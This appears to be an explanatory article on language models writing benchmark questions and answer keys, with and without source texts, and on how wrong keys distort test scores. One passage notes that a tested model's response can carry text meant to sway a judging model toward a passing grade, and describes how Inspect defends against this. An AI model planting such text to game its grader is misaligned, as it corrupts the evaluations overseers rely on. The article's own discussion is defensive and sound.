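# Writing benchmark questions and reference answers with language models, with and without a source text

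## What a benchmark question needs, and why models are used to write them

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. It combines a set of questions or tasks with a metric, a rule that turns a system's responses into a score. The word comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a groove into a fixed surface and measured heights from it (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). Developers now run benchmarks throughout a model's development and report the scores when they release it. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

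People used to write nearly all benchmark questions. Today language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a given text, write many of the questions and reference answers used to test other language models. This is a concern because a model can get an answer wrong, and its answer becomes the standard for judging other models' answers.

An item is a benchmark question together with its stored answer, called the reference answer or key. The question writer is the model that produces the item, and the tested model is the model that answers the question.

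The example from here on is a benchmark item about an eighteenth-century war. Its background text comes from SQuAD, a reading test for machines. For *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and every answer had to be a stretch of text from the paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced a second version, which added questions that the paragraph cannot answer. The example draws on a paragraph in that version about French successes against the British in North America. The French captured Fort Oswego in 1756 and Fort William Henry in 1757, and their naval deployments in 1757 protected Louisbourg, a fortress on Cape Breton Island that guarded the sea route to Quebec.

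Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, gave this paragraph to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and had it write a multiple-choice question. The question begins "In what year did French naval deployments successfully defend the key Fortress of Louisbourg" and goes on to mention Cape Breton Island and Quebec. The options are 1755, 1756, 1757 and 1758, and the answer marked correct is 1757.

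### From response to score

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade. A program extracts the letter from the response and compares it with the key, and the tested model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. However, the options can help a model answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. Random guessing on the Louisbourg question succeeds one time in four, and a model that has learned only that the fortress fell in July 1758 can probably rule out D.

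Without the options, the tested model has to produce "1757" itself, and a program has to recognise it. *Standard Scorers*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes several such checks in Inspect, the institute's program for running these tests. The strictest requires the whole response to equal the key after some tidying, so "1757" passes and "It was 1757" fails. A looser check requires only that the response end with the key, so it accepts "It was 1757" but also accepts the wrong answer "1758, not 1757".

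Short phrases can also be scored for partial overlap with the key, using F1. Let P (precision) be the share of the response's words that also occur in the key, and R (recall) the share of the key's words that also occur in the response. Then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the key is "1757", the response "summer of 1757" has P = 1/3 and R = 1, so it scores 0.5, which seems harsh for a correct answer with a little extra detail.

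String comparison does not work when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. If the question were how France held Louisbourg, "with naval deployments" and "by stationing a fleet there" would have to count as the same answer. Test makers use a judging model for such questions. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes a set-up in which the judging model receives the question, the response and the key (or another grading criterion), reasons about them, and ends with a C for correct or an I for incorrect.

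Majurski and Matuszek print a graded example that shows how generous such a judge can be. The question described a connected space that becomes completely disconnected when one point is removed, and asked what this implies. The reference answer was that a single point can be crucial to holding a space together. The response was that removing a point can have drastic and unpredictable consequences for a space's topology. The judging model passed this response, although it adds almost nothing to what the question had already stated and a stricter judge could reasonably have failed it.

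UK AISI also warns that grades for borderline answers can change between runs, because judging models usually run with some randomness. Test makers can reduce the randomness where the model allows it, or have several judges vote. They also have to guard against responses that contain text meant to influence the judge, such as a passing grade. Inspect therefore reads only the last grade in the judge's output, and it marks off the response with a random code that the tested model could not have known.

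All of these formats measure whether an answer agrees with the key, not whether it is historically correct. If the key had mistakenly been B, a tested model that correctly answered 1757 would lose the point under exact match and multiple choice, and a judging model that followed its instructions would also mark it wrong. Tests written by people also contain wrong keys, so this weakness predates model-written questions.

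### Why hand the writing to a model

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, its training cutoff, and that text may include any benchmark that was on the public web by then. When test items turn up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score partly reflects memory of the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the items as well as exact copies, and lists some ways they get in: a scrape of the benchmark's own files, a blog post that works through the solutions, a training set of similar questions and answers, or a developer who deliberately includes the test to climb a leaderboard.

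In the Louisbourg example, a model that learned the date from a history book has the knowledge the question is meant to measure. But a model that had already seen the question with its answer key would also respond "1757", so it is hard to tell from the response whether the answer came from general reading or from the test itself.

Developers can try to filter known benchmarks out of their training data, but people quickly copy new benchmarks into other datasets and forums, where a filter may miss them, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out. Items can also leak indirectly, when one model learns from the outputs of another that has seen them. Contamination can sometimes be detected afterwards, but *M-GATE* (2026) notes that detecting it does not undo the damage.

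One defence is to keep the questions private. *M-GATE*, a multilingual test of grammar and translation, does this and publishes only illustrative examples. Outsiders then find it harder to verify the results, which is Al-Lawati and colleagues' main objection to private tests.

The other common defence is to keep the questions new. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes LiveBench as publishing new questions every month from recent papers, news articles and datasets. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), LiveCodeBench keeps collecting programming problems from three competition sites and uses their release dates to test a model on problems published after its training cutoff. The questions need continual replacement because later models may have been trained on them, and changing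 them makes scores harder to compare over time.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, cautions that a recent date does not prove a test is uncontaminated either. New documents repeat old material. A Louisbourg question written today, for example, would still test a fact that is more than 250 years old.

Secret tests and renewed tests both need new questions, and paying people to write them is expensive. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to spend four minutes on each paragraph and paid them $9 an hour. At that pace, the dataset's 23,215 paragraphs take about 1,550 hours and cost roughly $14,000, not including second answers collected as a check. Any careful reader could write these questions, but questions on surgery or tax law need specialists, whose time costs far more. Majurski and Matuszek consider it impractical to have experts build a benchmark for every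 field.

When a benchmark saturates, the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so the test no longer separates them and someone has to write a harder one. Other subjects have no public test, such as a company's own manuals or a regulation that came out last month. Much the same reasons motivate *YourBench* (2025), a system that turns a user's documents into test questions.

### Writing from a source or from memory

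The simplest way to get a benchmark question from a model is to ask for one, such as a hard question about the Seven Years' War in North America with four options and the right answer marked. In this approach, unanchored generation, the model works from memory alone, with no text or data that anyone can use to check the marked answer.

In grounded generation, the question writer receives a source and writes the item from it. The source for the Louisbourg item is a paragraph. It could also be a database record with a field for the date of each siege, or the result of a calculation, such as the 46 days between the surrender of Fort William Henry on 9 August 1757 and the gale that scattered the British fleet off Louisbourg on 24 September.

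A model could produce the Louisbourg question word for word with or without a source text, but the source makes it easier to check. A checker who has the paragraph can find the sentence about Louisbourg and see "1757" in it within seconds. Without a source, the checker has to research the campaign or trust the model.

### Four properties that can fail separately

The key of the original Louisbourg item follows from its source and is also true. The question makes sense to someone who has never seen the paragraph, and only one of the options is right. These four properties are separate, since a small change to the item can remove any one of them and leave the rest in place.

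A key is supported when it follows from the source. Suppose the source paragraph covers only 1756 and 1757, but the question writer asks in what year of the Seven Years' War the British captured Louisbourg, keeps the four options, and makes D the key. That key is correct, because the British took the fortress in 1758. The question is also clear on its own, and no other option is right. But a checker who has only the paragraph can neither confirm nor reject the key. The question writer has relied on its memory despite having a source, so for this item the generation is unanchored rather than grounded.

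A supported key can still be false. Suppose a misprint in the paragraph dates the defence of Louisbourg to 1756, and the question writer follows it and makes B the key. The key then matches the source, but the correct year is 1757, when Lord Loudoun assembled nearly 12,000 troops at Halifax, along with a fleet, for the attempt on Louisbourg, as *A Joint Military and Naval Operation* (1938) recounts. Exactly one of the options is still right, but a tested model that picks it loses the point. Comparing the key with the paragraph will never expose the error. The prompt that Majurski and Matuszek use for automatic checking instructs the checking model to assume that the source is true, which makes sense for checking support but means that the check can't detect this kind of error.

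If the original question is shortened to "In what year did these deployments defend the fortress?" and the key stays at C, the question still works for a reader who has the paragraph. The key is still true and supported, and the paragraph makes clear which fortress is meant. But the question is no longer self-contained, so a tested model given only the question can't identify the fortress.

Whether that matters depends on how the test is run. In a reading test, the tested model also gets the paragraph, so it can tell what the short question refers to. SQuAD was a reading test, and its human writers produced questions like "What day was the game played on?" for a paragraph about Super Bowl 50. To pose such questions without the paragraph, Majurski and Matuszek had a model rewrite them to name the event. Their prompts also forbid phrases such as "as per the text", which refer to a document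 the tested model cannot see.

The last property is a single right answer. A writer might ask which fort the French captured from the British in 1756 or 1757, offer Oswego, William Henry, Louisbourg and Quebec, and make Oswego the key. The paragraph supports that key, the key is true, and the question needs no context. But William Henry is also correct, and a tested model that chooses it loses the point. In one of their prompts, Majurski and Matuszek ask the model to make sure that the four options are distinct and unambiguous. These options meet that requirement, but two of them answer the question. Asking about 1756 alone is one way to fix this, since of the four places only Oswego fell to the French that year.

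## Questions and answers invented without a source

Generating questions and answers without a source text first spread as a way to make training data. Language models follow requests much better after extra training on examples of instructions and good responses, which researchers call instruction tuning. Having people write these examples is slow and expensive. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) instead used GPT-3, an OpenAI model with no instruction tuning, to write them. Several later projects used the same method.

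### Self-Instruct step by step

The process starts with 175 tasks the researchers and their labmates wrote by hand. Each task has an instruction, such as sorting a list of numbers, and one worked instance with an output and usually an input. To get new instructions, a program draws eight existing ones, prints them as a numbered list and has GPT-3 continue the list. Six come from the human-written tasks, and two come from tasks the model wrote in earlier rounds, which adds variety.

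GPT-3 then determines whether a new instruction is a classification task, where the output must be one of a few fixed labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. For most other tasks it works input-first, writing an input and then its output. This worked badly for classification because the inputs were biased towards one label. For example, when the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences. It therefore handles classification tasks output-first, listing the possible labels and then writing an input to fit each one. No step checks that the input fits its label, so a sentence labelled "ungrammatical" may be grammatical.

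Finally, the program filters the instructions and instances. A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how similar two texts are by the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The program also removes instructions that are too long or too short, and those with words like "image" or "graph", since GPT-3 handles only text. It then drops exact duplicate instances, instances whose output repeats the input, and instances that have the same input but different outputs.

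No step checks whether an output is true. The closest is a filter that removes instances with the same input but different outputs. If GPT-3 had dated the defence of Louisbourg to 1756 in one such instance and to 1757 in another, the filter would have removed both. If it had written only the instance with 1756, the error would have stayed in the dataset.

The run cost about $600 and produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. One of the researchers reviewed 200 instructions with one instance each and found that 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input, and only 58% had a correct and acceptable output. 54% met all three criteria. GPT-3 was much better at writing tasks than at completing them, which would be a serious problem in a benchmark, where the model's output would serve as the reference answer.

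### An invented summary

A group at Stanford adapted the method to make a dataset called Alpaca. They used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and simplified the process by having the model write 20 instructions at a time, with one instance each, and by no longer treating classification tasks separately. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500.

*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) includes an Alpaca instance that asks for a summary of a New York Times article about the rise of AI. The input is only a web address, and the model that wrote the summary, text-davinci-003, could not open web pages. The summary still gives the article a title, "The Rise of Artificial Intelligence", and describes it as a look at AI's growing impact on the world. The model also wrote the request and the address, so the article may never have existed.

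Volunteers later corrected part of Alpaca by hand and with automatic rules. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 original instances that were missing from the corrected version and paired each with the most similar instance in that version. Three of the researchers compared the pairs without knowing which version each instance came from. They counted an instance as faulty only if all three agreed, after discussion, that the other instance in the pair was clearly better.

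This left 146 faulty instances. More than half of them (77) contained noise, such as leftover placeholder text or an output that repeats the instruction. Another 29 required something that a text-only model lacks, such as a picture or access to the web. Fourteen had factual or mathematical errors, 13 had other incorrect outputs, and 13 gave too little information to do the task. The sample came from instances that the volunteers had already changed or removed, so these counts don't measure how common the faults were in Alpaca as a whole.

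### Kinds of fault

Leftover placeholder text does little harm in a test question, but several of the other faults make an item useless. Wang and Katsaggelos (2026), in *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning*, give formal definitions of four faults in multiple-choice questions for students. In their set-up the model also writes an explanation of the answer. An item is faulty if any of these holds:

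- the explanation does not imply the answer
- the number of valid options is anything other than one
- the explanation makes a factual claim that is missing from a reference collection of proven facts
- a step of the reasoning or calculation reaches a wrong result.

Each fault counts as 0 or 1, and a weighted sum gives the item's overall score.

These conditions don't directly require the key to be true, but it must be true if the explanation implies it and everything in the explanation is correct. However, checking the explanation's facts requires the collection of proven facts, which is effectively a source. Without it, a model checking another model's facts can rely only on its own memory.

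The table below also includes missing input, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues treat separately. Three of its rows build on another Alpaca instance from their paper, whose output gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4. The output correctly adds the numbers to get 34 and divides by 5, but the result should be 6.8.

| Fault | Example | Effect in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key for the mean is 6.4 | A tested model that answers 6.8 loses the point |
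| Impossible question | The options for the mean are 6.2, 6.4, 6.6 and 7.0 | The point goes to whichever wrong option matches the key |
| Missing input | The question asks for a summary of an article but gives only its address | A tested model that admits it cannot open the page loses the point |
| Key and explanation in conflict | The explanation arrives at 6.8, but the key is the letter for 6.4 | A right answer loses the point, but a checker can spot the mistake by reading the item |

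Impossible questions are a fault only when the key pretends that they have an answer, unlike the deliberately unanswerable questions in SQuAD's second version.

Other questions have a correct answer key but reveal the answer. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) lists several such faults in model-written questions for data science courses. Some questions contained a hint to the answer. In others, the correct option was formatted differently from the rest or was the only one without a negation. These faults raise scores because a tested model can pick the right option without knowing the subject.

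### How often newer models get the key wrong

The Self-Instruct review describes a model from 2020, and later models make far fewer mistakes. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchMaker, a system that writes multiple-choice tests from a short description of what to test, with no source text. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, wrote the questions. The researchers checked 80 random items by hand and found three with a wrong answer key and three with no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3.5% and 15%.

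That was the rate after BenchMaker's own checks. As GPT-4o mini writes an item, it reviews each part before going on to the next. It then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one. This can catch occasional errors, but if the model has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer each time, the check will confirm the wrong key.

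For plain prompting, without these checks, Yuan and colleagues report only ratings from another model, Qwen-Plus, which rated the items on clarity and the correctness of their reference answers. On a scale where a human-written benchmark scores 1, the items scored 0.67 in competition mathematics, 0.89 on a broad range of academic subjects and 0.86 in common-sense reasoning. The ratings are only a rough guide, since Qwen-Plus flagged three of the six bad items in the hand-checked sample and two that the researchers had accepted.

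Wrong answer keys can also make a test look harder than it is. Yuan and colleagues suspect this happened with their mathematics test, where the tested models' error rate on the hardest fifth fell from 63% to 52% when the self-checks were added.

The same confusion can affect the search for hard questions. BenchMaker estimates an item's difficulty from how often the model's repeated answers disagree with the key, and it shows the model the hardest items as examples when asking for harder ones. A wrong key also produces disagreement, so the system may be selecting items with wrong keys along with hard ones. The quality rating for mathematics did fall, from 1.02 to 0.93, once BenchMaker began trying to make the questions harder.

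Today's leading models are much stronger than GPT-4o mini and would probably make fewer errors on the same questions, but newer models still invent details. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could supply references to real papers. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of the responses were fabricated and 31.8% were correct in every bibliographic field. References are unusually hard to recall exactly, so these figures don't estimate how often answer keys are wrong, but they do suggest caution about questions that ask for a precise name, date or number.

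### What a wrong key costs

Wang and colleagues argue that most of the faulty examples in their data were in the right format or partly correct, so a model could still learn from them. Their results support this, as training on the data raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, about one point below an OpenAI model trained with human annotations. The errors still did some harm, since training on outputs rewritten by a better model improved the results by a further 10%.

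Each training example changes the model only slightly, and a calculation with a wrong result can still show the model how to lay out the steps. A test item is used only to decide whether a response earns a point, so good formatting doesn't make up for a wrong reference answer.

The effect on a score is easy to work out. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, p the tested model's true accuracy, and w the chance that it reproduces a wrong key. On the items with correct keys, a share of 1 − e, the model earns the point when it is right, so these contribute (1 − e)p. On the rest it earns the point only by making the same mistake as the key, which contributes e·w. Together:

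observed accuracy = (1 − e)p + e·w

With BenchMaker's error rate of e = 0.075, a model with a true accuracy of 95% has an observed accuracy of 0.925 × 0.95, or 87.9%, if it never reproduces a wrong key (w = 0). If it reproduces 60% of the wrong keys (w = 0.6), it gains 4.5 points and scores 92.4%. Two equally accurate models can therefore score 4.5 points apart because one shares more of the question writer's mistakes.

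A perfect model would score 92.5% on this test, because it would never reproduce a wrong key. That is slightly more than the 95% model would score with w = 0.6. If w were above about 0.62, the less accurate model would score higher.

The size of w depends on how often models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors tended to coincide, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that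 models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

To reproduce a wrong key, the tested model must also get the question wrong and make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues measured only how often mistakes match when both models are wrong, so their figures are not quite w. A rate of 60% gives w = 0.6 only if the tested model fails every question that the question writer got wrong. If it fails half of them, w is 0.3 and the observed accuracy in the example is 90.1%. The highest values of w are likely when a model takes a test that it wrote itself.

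Kim and colleagues also tried something very close to a model-written answer key when they treated one model's answers as correct and graded the other models against them. Models less accurate than the one supplying the answers scored too high, especially if they came from the same company. More accurate models scored too low because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever that model had made a mistake.

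Yuan and colleagues derive an equivalent formula but draw a more reassuring conclusion. They assume that the two models being compared do equally well on the faulty items, in which case wrong keys shrink the gap between the models without changing their order. They add that, under this assumption, wrong keys do not affect the statistical significance of a ranking, because e cancels out of their test.

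It cancels only if the observed scores are taken as given, but wrong keys change those scores. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 95% and 93%, with e = 0.075 and w = 0 for both. By Yuan and colleagues' own significance test, telling them apart with the same confidence then takes about 2.4 times as many questions as with perfect keys. The assumption of equal treatment is also doubtful when a tested model is related to the question writer.

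Errors in an answer key are more likely to leave the ranking of models unchanged when none of the tested models helped write the key. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 existing medical questions and flagged 125 of the questions. Removing these raised the scores of all twelve tested models by two to three points and changed their ranking only by breaking a tie. Of the 60 flagged questions on which the leading models had disagreed, the auditor rated 39 as ambiguous and only four as having a wrong key.

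### Checking keys without a source

A test maker who has no source can check whether other models agree with the answer key. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* for a set of 57,750 generated questions and answers in nine fields of engineering. They estimated the risk of hallucination at no more than 1.7%, based partly on how far leading models from different companies agreed. But Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models are also the most likely to share errors, so this check can miss a wrong answer if the leading models all make the same mistake.

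Having models vote on the answer does not solve this. On the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a wrong answer often got more votes.

Agreement among models is more informative when their shared answer differs from the key. On 94 questions in the medical test, all twelve models gave answers that differed from the key, and at least eight chose the same one. The auditor, itself a language model, found a problem with 59 of these questions. It may share some of the tested models' errors, and clinicians have yet to review the flagged questions. In a test written by a model, this warning sign will often be missing, because tested models that share the question writer's mistake will agree with the key.

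Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, have models check each other's answers instead. One model writes a mathematics question and its own answer, and every other model in the group looks for errors. A critic has to point to something specific, such as a counterexample or a faulty step in the algebra. Other models then judge the objection. If they disagree, a person decides, and needs to follow only the disputed part of the solution. A single successful objection removes the question.

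Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a surviving answer may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed the error. The method also depends on wrong answers containing a flaw that someone can point to. Wrong answers in mathematics often do, but if a key wrongly dates the defence of Louisbourg to 1756, there is no faulty step to find, and someone has to look up the date.

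## Giving the question writer information the tested model lacks

A question writer that has the Louisbourg paragraph can take the date from it, while the tested model gets only the question. Material that only the question writer sees is called privileged information, and the main argument for grounded generation depends on it. The argument has three premises:

- restating a fact from a text is easier than recalling it
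- the text is reliable
- the tested model does not have the text when it answers.

The first two imply that a model can write correct answer keys even for facts it would get wrong from memory. With the third, it can also write questions harder than any it could answer unaided. Correct keys and hard questions are separate benefits, and most of the evidence is about hard questions.

### Testing the premises

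Models often fail to recall facts they have learned. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply its missing part when given a context like the one in which the fact originally appeared. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering ordinary questions without reasoning first. A question writer with the article in front of it avoids most of these failures.

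But this advantage is shrinking. When the same two models could reason before answering, they failed on only 11–12% of the facts. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and with questions that reverse the order in which the article gives a fact, the cases where direct recall is worst.

Models also make mistakes when they work from a text. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 out of 100 for staying faithful to a supplied document and 63.2 for answering from memory. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored lower with documents (69.0) than from memory (76.4), according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The two scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that Gemini 3 Pro recalls better than it reads. The document task requires long responses in which many claims can be wrong, and copying one date is much easier. A question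 writer with a source text is therefore most likely to give a correct reference answer when that answer is short and appears in the text.

Texts can be wrong too, but their errors are easier to fix than errors from a model's memory, which can't be traced to a source. Someone who finds a misprint in the Louisbourg paragraph can correct every item based on it.

For the argument to work, it's enough that the tested model has to recall what the question writer can read, even if the model has trained on the same text. The third premise may otherwise seem doubtful, because almost every tested model has trained on Wikipedia and, if Calderon and Yona are right, the leading models have stored most of its facts.

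So the advantage also depends on the rules of the test. A tested model with web search can open the same Wikipedia article, and then the question measures how well it searches. People now often use models with search, so a score from memory alone may be a poor guide to how well a model will do in practice.

### AutoBencher

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) built the argument into a system called *AutoBencher*. Given a broad subject such as history, GPT-4 Turbo proposes narrower topics and writes questions and answers on each. In slightly simplified notation:

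(q, a) ~ writer(I, c)

â ~ tested model(q)

Here c is the topic, I is the privileged information, q is the question and a is the answer key. The tilde means the model generates the left side from the terms in brackets. The tested model's answer, â, depends only on q. GPT-4 Turbo then judges whether â agrees with a.

For history, economics and science, the extra information, I, is a set of Wikipedia articles found by searching for the topic. Each question has to make sense without the articles and have an answer that they confirm. For mathematics, I is a set of Python libraries. GPT-4 Turbo writes each question along with a program that computes the answer, and the program's output becomes the reference answer. The tested models have to answer without running code.

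For tests in other languages, the question writer's advantage is access to a translation system. GPT-4 Turbo first writes the question and reference answer in English from Wikipedia, and a model then translates both. Models tend to reason better in English, so the writer can work in its best language while the tested model gets only the translation. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't work for languages that the translating model handles badly.

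They also suggest giving the question writer more computing time, or using tasks that are easier in one direction than the other. For example, a model can browse the web until it comes across an obscure fact and then write a question about it. The tested model has to find that one fact among everything else on the web, which is much harder.

AutoBencher uses no privileged information when it writes harmful requests to test whether models refuse them. The correct response to a harmful request is always a refusal, so the writer doesn't need a source to know the reference answer. That answer is wrong only if the request is harmless. Human raters scored the requests from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely harmful), and the researchers removed only those that averaged 1, which is a low bar. One published example asks for a workshop in which office teams must "sacrifice" a colleague's project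 for the good of the company, and it's hard to see why a model should refuse.

### The search for hard topics

When GPT-4 Turbo chooses topics without feedback, it tends to pick well-known ones that are too easy. AutoBencher therefore scores each topic on three measures, using the accuracies of all the tested models:

- Difficulty is 1 minus the accuracy of the best model.
- Separability is the average distance between a model's accuracy and the mean accuracy.
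- Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those that a regression predicts from their scores on older tests.

If three models score 56%, 50% and 44%, for example, difficulty is 0.44 and separability is 0.04. Novelty is high when the models rank in an order that older tests would not predict. AutoBencher chooses the topic with the highest value of novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability. To avoid trivia, it considers only topics whose Wikipedia article has more than 500,000 views.

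The search runs for eight rounds. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, and a model answers them. The next prompt lists the topics so far with the model's accuracy on each and asks for harder topics. After the last round, the system tests all the models, picks the best topic and writes a larger set of questions on it. A run costs about $15, not counting these final tests. The topics it found included the Permian extinction and Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

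AutoBencher's questions were much harder than those in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam benchmark. The best model missed 10% of MMLU's history questions and 6% of its economics questions, compared with 44% and 32% of AutoBencher's. Part of the gap comes from the format, since MMLU gives four answer options per question and AutoBencher gives none. The table shows the best model's error rate on AutoBencher and three variations of it.

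| Set of questions | History | Economics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | 44% | 32% | 48% |
| AutoBencher without accuracy feedback | 26% | 21% | 14% |
| Questions by people with Wikipedia, on AutoBencher's topics | 27% | 13% | 27% |
| AutoBencher without Wikipedia | – | 0% | – |

The last row is the most direct test of privileged information. GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without Wikipedia, and both Claude 3 Opus and a later version of GPT-4 Turbo got all of them right. The median model scored 95%, so the questions hardly separated the models. On the economics questions written with Wikipedia, the later GPT-4 Turbo scored 62%. This is good evidence that a source lets a model write questions it could not answer unaided.

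This result is weaker evidence that a source improves the reference answers. Li and colleagues did not check the reference answers for the questions written without Wikipedia, but most were probably right, and the questions were too easy. If many of the reference answers had been wrong, Claude 3 Opus could have got a perfect score only by making the same mistakes as GPT-4 Turbo or through very lenient grading.

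BenchMaker gets hard questions without a source text by searching for them. On the hardest fifth of its mathematics questions, Yuan and colleagues found an average error rate of 77%, about the same as the 75% on a human-written test. But wrong reference answers may account for some of that difficulty.

### Whether AutoBencher's keys are right

Human raters found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's items. The rate was about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. Computer science PhD students checked the mathematics. For the other subjects, GPT-4 Turbo picked out the paragraph that seemed to contain the answer, and crowdworkers checked the key against that paragraph. If the paragraph didn't contain the answer, crowdworkers checked the full article.

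The check on these other subjects therefore measures whether Wikipedia supports the key, not whether the key is true. But wrong keys of the kind the raters found can't explain much of the difficulty. If 7% of the history keys are wrong and the best model was marked wrong on all of them, its error rate on the remaining questions would still be about 40%, compared with 44% overall.

Badly worded questions may matter more. One question is what happened to the ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, during the Permian–Triassic extinction. The reference answer is that they "suffered a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event". That may well match the article, but it describes an earlier time than the one in the question. A tested model would probably be marked wrong for answering that the main event nearly wiped them out.

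Human-written questions on the same topics give another reason to suspect the wording. Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth or seventh of 17 models on the MMLU subjects but between 14th and 16th on AutoBencher's three topics. On the human-written questions, it was again 15th in economics but eighth in history and fifth in science. Its weakness on Fordism, the economics topic, therefore seems real, but its low rank in history and science seems to have depended on how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions.

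Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, suspect that many model-written tests look hard for bad reasons. They had models write questions from outlines of a subject's topics and terms, with no source texts. The share of items their checks rejected ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. Models with higher rejection rates tended to write tests that separated strong models from weak ones less well, with a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous questions and unstable answer keys. That is plausible, but the correlation rests on only six models and shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

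### LM-Examiner and questions from memory

A model can also avoid wrong answer keys by asking only about things it knows well. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) took this approach with LM-Examiner, described in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*. In a pilot study, they had GPT-4 grade another model's answers to an existing set of questions, and 18 of its 100 judgments were wrong. They attributed the errors mainly to gaps in GPT-4's knowledge, so they had GPT-4 write its own questions and told it to ask only about subjects it fully understood.

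Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten questions in each of 1,000 fields from memory. The system stores no reference answers, so GPT-4 grades each response from its own knowledge. To check that GPT-4 knew the material, they had it answer 100 of the questions, and human experts found every answer correct. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of LM-Examiner's questions, and on 97.7% of those that only required remembering a fact. Li and colleagues contrast this with an accuracy of "only around 60%" on AutoBencher. That figure matches the economics score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which scored lower in history (51%) and science (42%).

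AutoBencher's questions were much harder for ChatGPT than LM-Examiner's, but privileged information can't explain the whole gap. AutoBencher searches for topics that models get wrong, while LM-Examiner draws its fields at random from a list of Google search categories. LM-Examiner may also grade generously. It gave full marks to 96.5% of the responses from Vicuna-13B, a small model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. LLaMA-13B, the model Vicuna was built from, got full marks on only 54%, even with five worked examples in its prompt. Bai and colleagues think the fine-tuning mostly taught Vicuna how to present its answers rather than new facts.

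Scores also depend on which model is the examiner. In a smaller trial, several models took turns writing questions and grading the others' answers. Claude gave ChatGPT full marks 41% of the time, while Bard, Google's chatbot, gave it full marks every time. The questions differed too, so the gap doesn't measure strictness alone, but it makes full marks from one examiner hard to compare with accuracy on another test.

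A lower score on AutoBencher also doesn't show that its reference answers are more often correct, since wrong reference answers lower scores too. Human checkers found no errors in 100 LM-Examiner answers and errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's, but this comparison isn't fair because LM-Examiner's questions are easier to answer correctly. Isolating the effect of a source on the reference answers would require writing equally hard questions on the same topics with and without it and having experts check both sets.

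### A comparison in Malaysian mathematics

*Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics* (Abdul Wahid, Nadim and colleagues, 2025) compared the same model with and without a source text. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions in Malay on rational numbers, the first chapter of the first-year secondary syllabus. Two of the four versions of the system used only a prompt naming the topic. The other two also retrieved passages from 84 pages of teachers' notes. One of these split the notes into chunks with a standard tool, and the other was designed to keep each worked example in one piece. Each version produced 100 questions.

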